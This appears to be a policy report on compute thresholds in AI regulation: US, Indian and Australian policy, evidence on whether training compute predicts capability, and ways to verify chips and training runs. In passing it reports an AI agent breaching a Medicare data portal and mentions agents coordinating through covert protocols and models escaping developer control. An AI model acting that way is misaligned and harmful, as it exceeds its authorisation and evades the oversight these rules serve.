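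Trump also disputes the danger. He told reporters on 13 September that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Of the stated reasons, this one is most consistent with the policy. Compute thresholds are largely meant to warn of capabilities that no model has yet, and that warning is of little use to someone who expects those capabilities never to arrive or never to do harm. The order addresses cyberattacks by AI models, which had already happened.

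Vance was also suspicious of the leading companies' motives. He found it odd that they were "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as IANS reported in *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not explain what the companies stood to gain, but the remark resembles the older complaint that regulation protects large firms from small ones. He did say that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", so he was not ruling out rules altogether.

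On 29 September Trump objected to outside inspection on the grounds that models are "very complex" and hard for an outsider to examine. He expected companies to police themselves and the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused the technology. Section 4 of the order likewise directs the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. But the difficulty of inspection is a reason to favour compute as a measure, since a regulator can estimate it without examining the model. The administration instead chose a classified test, which requires the kind of examination that Trump called hard.

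### What reporters and analysts infer

The Congressional Research Service points to another explanation, "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety (making models behave in line with human values) to AI security (protecting systems from attack). If that is right, the government dropped the compute threshold along with the concern it served. The shift is visible in the texts, whatever its motive.

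Reporters have paid more attention to people. They have covered Sacks's part in the May delay, and Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Nolan describes a worry among smaller developers that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules in private. These accounts may help explain why the framework is voluntary and unpublished, but none includes evidence that anyone in the White House considered and rejected a compute threshold in 2026.

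The threshold's origin in Joe Biden's order does not by itself explain why officials avoided it. The text of Order 14409 is plainly hostile to Biden's order, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it also revives several tasks resembling those in his.

### Compulsion under export law

The administration has made exceptions to its preference for voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, the month of the order, the government used export law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service cites one such case, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such a step affects companies' willingness to cooperate under the order.

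The directive did not contradict clause 3(c), which limits only section 3 and does not affect the government's other legal powers. But it shows that the government can use those powers on developers even though the framework is voluntary. A company deciding whether to offer a model for review has to consider that officials can act under a different law if they dislike what they find.

The case that the Congressional Research Service describes, like the order, concerned what a finished model could do. Chip export controls are the administration's only binding rules on compute itself, and they apply to hardware that leaves the country. An American developer that trains a model on chips in the United States needs no licence and does not have to report the run, however large it is.

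## Why India and Australia left compute rules out

The United States left training runs unregulated even though American companies carry out most of the largest ones. India and Australia, by contrast, have no developers near the frontier, and both want much more computing power than they have. Epoch AI estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together account for only about 18 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022. A government in that position may see little reason to restrict training runs that happen elsewhere.

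### The Indian guidelines

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote them after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 public comments. The guidelines have no legal force. They contain no compute threshold, no duty to report a training run and no separate category for frontier models.

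The omission follows from the committee's general approach, which is to have existing regulators govern AI applications in their own sectors and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". The central bank would handle AI in finance, for example. A general-purpose model is trained before anyone has decided what it will be used for, so no sector's regulator is responsible for the training run.

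The committee also saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage, because existing statutes cover many of the harms that concerned it. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to deepfake impersonation, and the data protection act applies to training on personal data without consent. Indian law therefore covers some training, based on the data used rather than the amount of compute.

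The committee did consider severe risks, listing loss of control over AI systems as one of six categories and warning that AI agents might coordinate through covert protocols. Its remedies are human review of critical decisions, automatic circuit breakers where systems act too fast for people to follow, audit trails, and regular testing in critical sectors. These measures mostly protect against systems already in use and would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control during training. That gap matters less in a country where nobody is training such a model.

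A compute threshold also fits badly with the committee's approach to evidence. The committee recommends basing India's risk framework on "empirical evidence of harm", collected partly through a national database of AI incidents, and tells regulators to prioritize real and present harm. A government that waits for incidents will find it hard to justify a rule meant to warn of them in advance.

The guidelines come closest to compute reporting in their chapter on accountability, where the committee writes that regulators need to understand "the flow of resources (data, compute)" through the development and deployment of AI systems. A ministry could base a reporting duty on this. But the committee does not say how much compute would trigger a report or who would have to file one, and its aim is to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, not to find dangerous models.

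### A national pool of chips

Elsewhere, the guidelines describe compute as a scarce resource that the state should supply. By the end of August 2025 the government was offering start-ups, researchers and developers 38,231 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) at subsidised rates. It was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer chips for strategic uses, and funding up to a quarter of the compute costs of four start-ups developing Indian models, through grants and equity. The committee also presents access to compute as a safety measure, because developers need chips to test their models and safeguards.

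This policy is older than the guidelines. Amlan Mohanty's *Compute for India* (2024) describes an internal ministry document that aimed to expand capacity and make it affordable, with a target of at least 10,000 GPUs. The pool has since grown to about 38,000. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), released by the government's Press Information Bureau in February, gives a new target of 100,000. Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has announced the next 20,000. Users pay 65 rupees per GPU-hour, which Tech Observer puts at roughly a third of the price elsewhere.

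If every chip in the pool delivered 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the rate assumed earlier for an H100, the whole pool could reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 76 days. In practice, nobody could use it that way. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that fourteen companies won bids to supply the chips, which come from several manufacturers. Many users also share them. A start-up with 2,000 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. An Indian law with the American threshold would probably cover no user of the pool, while one with the EU's might soon cover a few.

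The government could also use the subsidy to learn about large training runs without passing a new law. Users get access through an official portal, so officials could require them to disclose any very large run as a condition of the subsidized price. This wouldn't cover companies that buy or rent chips privately.

### Innovation over restraint

The third of the committee's seven principles, or sutras, is "Innovation over Restraint". Under this principle, governments should prefer responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. Read literally, it applies only when the options are otherwise equal, so it doesn't settle whether a regulator should adopt a rule that costs little and might prevent a serious harm.

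The committee advises regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements" such as licences and mandatory approvals unless these are necessary, and to choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves the objective. Like the American argument about growth, this advice counts against caps and licences for training but hardly against compute reporting.

For now the committee prefers voluntary codes, standards and audits. It argues that companies can adapt these quickly as risks change, and that experience with them will provide evidence for binding rules later. Companies that adopt them might get government certification, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with some legal immunity. The committee expects some of these measures to become compulsory as the industry matures.

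Mohanty, who sat on the committee, defended this choice when the guidelines came out. He told Krishnan (2025), in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, that the EU imposes "strict, rule-based obligations" whereas India favours self-regulation, which gives developers more freedom to innovate while still managing risks. In a paper on self-regulation earlier that year, he had similarly explained that the government supported it as a way to combine economic growth with attention to risk. At the launch, the ministry's top civil servant said that India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation" (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025, *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines*).

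Most of these reasons for avoiding the European system as a whole do not apply to its compute threshold. Krishnan quotes a software executive who says that a financial start-up in Bengaluru, for example, can launch an AI system for assessing customers faster in India than under the EU's risk classification. But that classification is separate from the compute threshold, which few start-ups reach.

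The guidelines also contain no argument against compute thresholds. Their annex summarises AI policy in thirteen jurisdictions but mentions no such threshold, even in the entry on the EU, whose threshold had been in effect for three months. The committee may have discussed the idea in private, but the published evidence suggests that India chose an approach in which the question never came up, rather than considering thresholds and rejecting them.

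Indian critics did not raise compute rules either. Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Krishnan that India needed a dedicated AI law because nobody faces legal consequences for ignoring the guidelines. Urvashi Aneja of the research firm Digital Futures Lab objected that the guidelines do not address lost jobs, psychological and environmental harm, or market concentration. The last objection is slightly unfair, since the committee lists market concentration as a source of systemic risk.

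Rudra Chaudhuri, director of the think tank Carnegie India, offers a broader explanation in The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). He contrasts India's interest in adoption and public benefit with American and Chinese discussions, which he thinks often revolve around superintelligence. Chaudhuri is an outside analyst, but his view agrees with what the committee wrote.

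### India reconsiders a law

On 19 December 2025 the Indian government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law across all sectors at that stage. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports that by 23 October 2026 Vaishnaw thought the risks had "crossed a threshold" and now required legislation. He was referring to the level of danger, not to a compute threshold. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain the change in position or set out any draft obligations.

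Earlier that month, Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He said his priorities were the safe use of AI and the danger of deepfakes, and he wanted industry to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He did not mention limits on training. While planning regulation, the government also continued with its plan to expand compute, proposing to add another 10,000 GPUs and guarantee their use for up to five years, according to Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*.

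The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). That explanation suggests that officials are now paying attention to frontier models, but it does not show whether they will propose duties for developers or use compute to determine which developers have them.

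### Australia's dropped guardrails

Australia came closer than India to regulating model developers directly. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory guardrails that, according to the Indian committee's annex, covered both AI in high-risk settings and general-purpose models. The guardrails for general-purpose models were more important for frontier AI because they would apply to developers regardless of how customers used the models.

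The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails. According to White & Case's *Australia's National AI Plan*, the government will instead clarify and strengthen existing laws that apply to all technologies, and publish more guidance on responsible practice. The existing laws include those on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and online safety. The Plan also includes an AI safety institute. The law firm concludes that Australia will not have an economy-wide AI law soon. Without one, a compute threshold would need another legal basis, and the existing laws mostly deal with how companies treat people, not how they train models.

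The same Plan seeks investment in data centres. It describes foreign capital as critical and Australia as well placed to become the Indo-Pacific's leading data centre destination. A government competing for that investment has a reason to avoid duties that rival hosts do not impose. White & Case's account does not link this aim to the decision to drop the guardrails, so the link is plausible but unproven.

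Australia has some control over who owns large computing facilities. White & Case expects foreign purchases of significant compute assets to attract scrutiny, for national security reasons or because the assets count as critical infrastructure. Such a review covers the investor and need not cover which models customers later train there. The firm also thinks Australia will have to do more to align with its neighbours on safety thresholds, among other things, to become a regional hub.

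Events in 2026 put pressure on Australia's decision to leave compute rules out. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI. Australia could use a compute threshold to determine which developers must report such incidents promptly, as California's law does, although a threshold would not have stopped the agent.

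### The United Kingdom and Japan

The Indian committee's annex describes a roughly similar approach in two richer countries with strong research sectors. The United Kingdom has existing regulators apply a common set of principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields. Japan passed a law to promote AI in May 2025, which created a central strategy body and relies on non-binding guidelines and voluntary compliance. These short summaries show that both countries prefer flexible rules. They don't mention rules on compute, but either country may still have some, since the annex also omits the EU's compute threshold.

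A shortage of chips or developers may therefore explain little of the preference for light rules. A country with a modest position in AI can still adopt a compute threshold, as South Korea did at 10^26 FLOP.

### Whether there is anything to regulate

The simplest defence of the omission is that a compute threshold in India or Australia would bind almost no domestic firm. The Indian committee does not quite make this argument, but it warns against burdensome rules while the industry is at a "nascent stage". The numbers support the argument, at least for now. The committee encourages small, "lightweight" models, and a model with 5 billion parameters would need about 330 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

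But this defence undercuts the argument about innovation, because if no domestic firm is above the threshold, none has to pay to comply with it. The remaining drawbacks are that a threshold would take up the time of legislators and officials, which the Indian committee treats as limited, and might put off foreign companies. Whether a threshold is worth these drawbacks depends on what it could achieve beyond domestic developers.

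A country could regulate companies that sell models there, wherever they trained them. The EU does this, so American developers have to account for its compute threshold. India could probably do the same, because few companies would want to lose such a large market. Australia has less bargaining power, and a developer that found its rules too burdensome might delay releasing new models there. Either country could reduce that risk by copying a threshold and duties that developers already face elsewhere.

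Governments could also apply compute rules to data centres. Business Standard reports that successful bidders in India's GPU programme are likely to offer capacity to companies abroad, and Australia is seeking to host the region's computing. India had about 1,500 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, four times as much as in 2020, according to Tech Observer. A foreign developer could rent enough capacity in either country for a large training run, and the government there would not necessarily know. Customer checks or cluster registration would apply to the local operator, so they would work even if every large customer were foreign.

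India already requires environmental clearance, which covers matters such as water supply, for AI data centre projects with more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area, according to *AI Data Centres Need Green Nod* (2026). Officials can therefore find out where the largest new sites will be, but they would need a separate rule to learn how much computing power a site contains and who is renting it.

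India and Australia depend on foreign chips, which limits how far either could regulate compute alone. In January 2025, the United States proposed limits on chip exports to most countries, in a rule it later rescinded. The think tank Takshashila Institution warned in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (2025) that Indian companies accepting American conditions would find it costly to switch to Chinese hardware later. India cannot threaten to cut off a developer's chip supply as Washington can, but it can still require operators on its own soil to keep records.

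The harder problem is a model that a foreign company trains abroad but that causes harm at home. India's central bank took this danger seriously in June 2026, when it gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of cyber risks from frontier AI. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* links the order to models like Anthropic's Mythos. India's government may also ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

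Both responses concern the users of AI and suit the committee's approach of regulating by sector. They can make a bank harder to attack and a defence contractor less dependent on a foreign supplier. But avoiding a foreign model does not protect against an attacker who uses it, and a bank cannot prepare for a new capability until it learns that the capability exists. Early notice would have to come from the developer or from the government of the country where it trains its models. Order 14409 does not guarantee that Indian banks or Australian hospitals will be among the trusted partners who receive American models early.

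## Does training compute identify the most dangerous models?

A compute threshold gives early warning only if dangerous models tend to cross it. Frontier models have improved mostly because developers trained them with more compute, which supports the use of thresholds. But once one developer reaches a given level of ability, others reach it with far less compute, so a threshold fixed in law can miss their models.

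### Evidence from 809 models

The largest recent dataset comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

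Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute in FLOP. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the model term captures the rest. The 0.79 means ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would take a model from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in score, and almost half is not explained by compute, date or developer. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last, and find that greater compute accounts for the whole improvement.

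That frontier result depends heavily on one uncertain number. The dataset puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Epoch AI had previously estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and now places it above 10^26. If the true figure were 10^26, compute would account for about two-thirds of the improvement under the same equation. Compute was still the largest factor at the frontier when the researchers left out the outside estimates for proprietary models, so the finding that compute matters most is more secure than the percentage. They also excluded ten reasoning models, and when they included those, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale.

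A regulator also needs to know how capable a model trained just below the compute threshold could be. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, fitting this ceiling to earlier models and checking it against later ones. On four of six tasks the ceiling stayed fairly stable, so better post-training had not let later developers get much more out of the same compute. It was less stable on the other two, so a threshold based on those tasks would have gone out of date sooner.

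These benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger, but there is some direct evidence about hacking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capability was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The average lag on its general index was four months. Hacking ability therefore seems to appear first in the leading developers' closed models, as general ability does. Neither index provides much evidence about help with biological weapons, where a specialised model might be dangerous without being generally capable.

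### How fast efficiency erodes a threshold

Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute, a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. The yearly rate is unreliable because their coefficients place the entire gain before mid-2024. Differences between models are larger still. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to get the same score. Some of that gap may be error in the compute figures, but it is well over the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

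Other estimates of yearly progress range widely, from 3× to 60× in *The Closing Window* (2026). The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, then combines the trends using subjective weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a similar check, which looks directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Its author, whose own statistical model produced one of the estimates reviewed, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because few developers publish their compute, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and the statistical models assume that all laboratories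 are equally efficient at any given time.

The table shows how much compute would match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

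If training efficiency triples each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. The equivalent model would fall below the 10^26 thresholds in California, New York and South Korea almost immediately, and below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about two years and five weeks. The strictest treaty proposal, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, would cover it for about four years. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, the EU's threshold would cover it for one year and the treaty's for about two.

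The table is based on the assumption that innovations help small training runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most innovations work like this, developers with little compute gain less from them, and thresholds become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

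Better training data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Some of that data comes from larger models, so part of the measured "efficiency" comes from compute that someone else used for those models.

### Distillation

Training a small model on a larger one's answers takes very little compute by itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into other models. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the 6ND formula gives 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP for this step, about 1/13,000 of the EU's threshold. The smaller model's earlier pre-training took far more compute.

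The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 72 per cent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34 per cent, but it came much closer to R1 on mathematics problems, with 84 per cent against 97. Distillation can therefore save a great deal of compute on a narrow skill and less on broad ability. Epoch AI guesses that the saving on broad ability is several-fold and doubts that a model a hundred times smaller could match its teacher on all kinds of task.

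It is also unclear how much developers gain by learning from the very best models. Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that Chinese laboratories do not use the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because they could not afford to and the benefit would be modest. Developers of the best models can also keep them private.

Techniques that reduce the compute needed for only one skill matter more for safety than for commercial competition, since an attacker may want only that skill. But distillation copies an ability that a larger model already has. If the threshold covered the larger model, the government would have known that the ability existed, though not who was copying it.

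### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though it very likely took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. The techniques behind reasoning models let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

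In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who previously spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The same proportional cut in total compute would reduce a 10^26 FLOP run to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as would two years of efficiency tripling annually. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

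The change also made the largest training runs less likely to produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute in the largest runs grew about fivefold each year. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with o3 beating GPT-4.5 despite weaker pre-training.

This problem could shrink. Reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute when developers began to scale it up, so they could multiply it many times without raising the total much. Epoch AI expected that to end within about a year, because post-training would by then take up much of the training compute. Further gains from reinforcement learning would then noticeably raise the FLOP total under laws that count every stage of training, as California's and the EU's do.

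### Inference compute

Those laws still leave out inference compute. A developer or user can use more of it by letting a model reason for longer, having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer, or having it work through a long task with software tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the true trade-off surely differs between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked, as with a software exploit.

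The compute involved is tiny compared with training. Suppose a user runs a model with 100 billion active parameters on a problem 1,000 times, generating 100,000 tokens each time. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses five million times as much. One H100 could do the user's 1,000 attempts in about 14 hours at the speed assumed earlier for training, though inference usually uses chips less efficiently.

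Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. A model that passed a safety test on a given inference budget could therefore become more capable a year later without further training, because its users could afford more attempts.

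### DeepSeek-R1 as a historical test

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. R1 nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is 4 × 10^25. By these figures, o1 was above the EU's threshold and R1 was below it, although the EU's duties did not yet apply. Both models were below 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would have covered neither.

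Much of the public discussion was about R1's cost, and the figures people quoted covered different things. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives $294,000 for turning an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, into R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments.

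Those omitted costs usually make up most of a developer's spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI, and 12.3 per cent and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share, which nobody outside the company knows, was in that range, developing V3 and R1 took between $26 million and $61 million of compute. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024.

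If DeepSeek's figures are accurate, the final run was still cheap, and a FLOP threshold counts only that run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train and performed about as well or slightly worse. The two models trained on similar amounts of text. Most of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

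R1 is strong evidence against using a fixed threshold to find every model above a given level of ability. It is weaker evidence against using compute to predict where new abilities will appear, because o1 came first, from a company with far more compute. A developer's total research compute may be a better predictor of new abilities than the compute used in its largest single run. This is one argument for the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer.

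### How many models cross the thresholds

CSIS, citing Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. An Epoch AI list from around mid-2025 named 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might have crossed that threshold. The number of models ever trained above 10^25 FLOP cannot fall, so the lower 2026 total of about 18 probably reflects stricter rules about which estimates to include.

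Few of these figures come from developers. Epoch AI labelled only nine of its 33 estimates "high-precision" and ten "speculative", including those for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where a company published too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as 5. Such an error can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Estimates made this way also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does.

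The known number of models above 10^26 is well below what forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 by the start of 2027, or about 10 in its conservative scenario. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) forecast, with 90 per cent confidence in each range, that 103 to 306 models would pass 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 would pass 10^26. If only about eighteen had passed 10^25 by May 2026, reaching 103 would take 85 more in just over two and a half years. That total looks much more achievable if the count starts from the longer list of 33.

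One explanation for the shortfall is that developers turned to reinforcement learning on smaller models, which neither forecast anticipated. Another is that developers have not disclosed all their large runs. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from mid-2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. OpenAI splits them between research and serving customers, but it is still hard to believe that the five largest developers together have completed only three runs of that size, so the public count is best treated as a minimum.

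The total also depends on the counting rules. Epoch AI counts V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run, and it leaves out models that no company has announced. A law that covered every modified version, or models kept for internal use, would apply to more models than Epoch counts.

### Possible remedies

A government that updates its threshold has to raise it to keep selecting only frontier models, or lower it to keep catching models above a fixed level of danger. A lower threshold soon covers harmless models too. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute. *The Closing Window* adds that compute-based governance would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A legislature also couldn't schedule cuts to the threshold in advance, because estimates of efficiency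 gains range from 2 to 50 times per year.

A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models per year through 2028, making the workload far steadier than under a fixed threshold. But the threshold can rise suddenly. In early January 2025 the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, just above R1's training compute. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 the following month, and a new model with o1's estimated compute would then have fallen below it. A developer would also need to know its competitors' compute to tell whether the rule applied, so the government would have to collect those figures and publish the current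 threshold.

The EU's power to designate individual models suits cases like R1 better. R1's weights were public, so officials could have tested it within days of its release, but by then anyone could have downloaded a copy. For a closed model, officials would first need a reason to ask for access. Designation can therefore catch models that a threshold misses, but it gives little warning.

Rules on inference would address what training thresholds leave out. Ansari assesses twenty mechanisms, including ways to monitor how customers use a model and to verify which model a provider is running. He finds that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use, though that does not mean they would work as regulation. He rates none of them adequate against a capable state running its own models, and they are much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines. As the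 example of 1,000 attempts shows, a worrying workload could also look like an ordinary day's use by a software company. Finding it would mean examining what customers ask, which intrudes on privacy far more than counting chip-hours does.

Among these options, a threshold near the frontier combined with designation fits the evidence best. The threshold would cover most training runs in which new abilities are likely to appear, and designation could cover later models that need less compute to train. Neither would reliably identify a small closed model with one dangerous skill.

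### The data that would settle the dispute

Researchers have mostly compared estimated compute with scores on general benchmarks. To measure how many dangerous models a threshold misses, they would need separate figures for the actual compute used in pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, for models above and below the threshold. They would also need each model's results on the same tests of hacking, biological and other dangerous skills, run at several inference budgets.

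With those data, a regulator could calculate what share of the models that failed a safety test were below the threshold, and how many months after the first failure those models appeared. A small share and long delays would support the case for thresholds. If small models often failed first, Hooker's criticism would hold where it matters most for safety. Repeating the efficiency experiments at 10^21 FLOP or more would help show how long any threshold could last.

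Developers already have the compute figures for their models, including those for post-training, where Epoch AI finds too little public data to estimate a trend. American officials have tested some of the same models under agreements with the companies. The government could compare the compute figures with the test results without publishing either, but developers would have to give it their FLOP totals.

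## Can a regulator verify chips and training runs?

The compute thresholds now in force rely on self-reported figures from developers. Ansari found in April 2026 that neither the EU nor the United States, under Biden's order, had set up an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported training runs. A regulator could already check many of these figures against commercial records, at least for developers that rent their chips. Finding hidden chips is much harder, and no chip yet keeps a secure record of the computations it runs.

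### What each method can show

A regulator may want to know where chips are, who is using them, what they are computing and whether there are chips it doesn't know about. No single method can establish all of this. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms by technical readiness. "Deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or working prototypes, "near-term" ones need engineering but no new research, and those that "require R&D" look plausible but have no working prototype. The lowest rating is "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not tests.

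| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster registration | Who owns each declared cluster, and its size | Undeclared clusters, and what the chips compute | Deployable as a reporting duty; near-term as a registry of individual chips |
| Cloud records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Data centres that developers own themselves | Deployable |
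| Customer checks | Who is renting, and who owns that business | What the customer does later | Near-term |
| Power data | That a site draws a large, steady load | Whether the load is AI training | Deployable for rough detection |
| Trade and purchase records | Which company bought the chips | Where the chips are now | Deployable for trade data |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | What it computes, and for whom | Near-term in software |
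| On-chip records | How many operations a chip performed | Work on older chips without the feature | Requires R&D |
| Inspections | Which chips are on a site | Past activity, and unknown sites | Deployable |
| Whistleblowers | Concealed runs or false reports | Anything no insider reveals | Not rated |

### Cloud records and customer checks

Cloud firms record the chip-hours they bill each customer for, as well as the customer's chip types, power draw and network use. Chip-hours limit how much computation a training run could have used. An H100 at full 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a customer that used 10 million chip-hours cannot have performed more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about twice that in 8-bit. Both figures are below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Showing that a customer exceeded the threshold is harder, because 100 million chip-hours could have gone into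 one training run or into hundreds of experiments and answers to users.

This check would work well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute. Google owns its data centres, so its records would be another form of self-reporting unless an outsider audited them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests auditing the capacity that cloud firms allocate to customers, and rates the idea as novel and of medium effectiveness.

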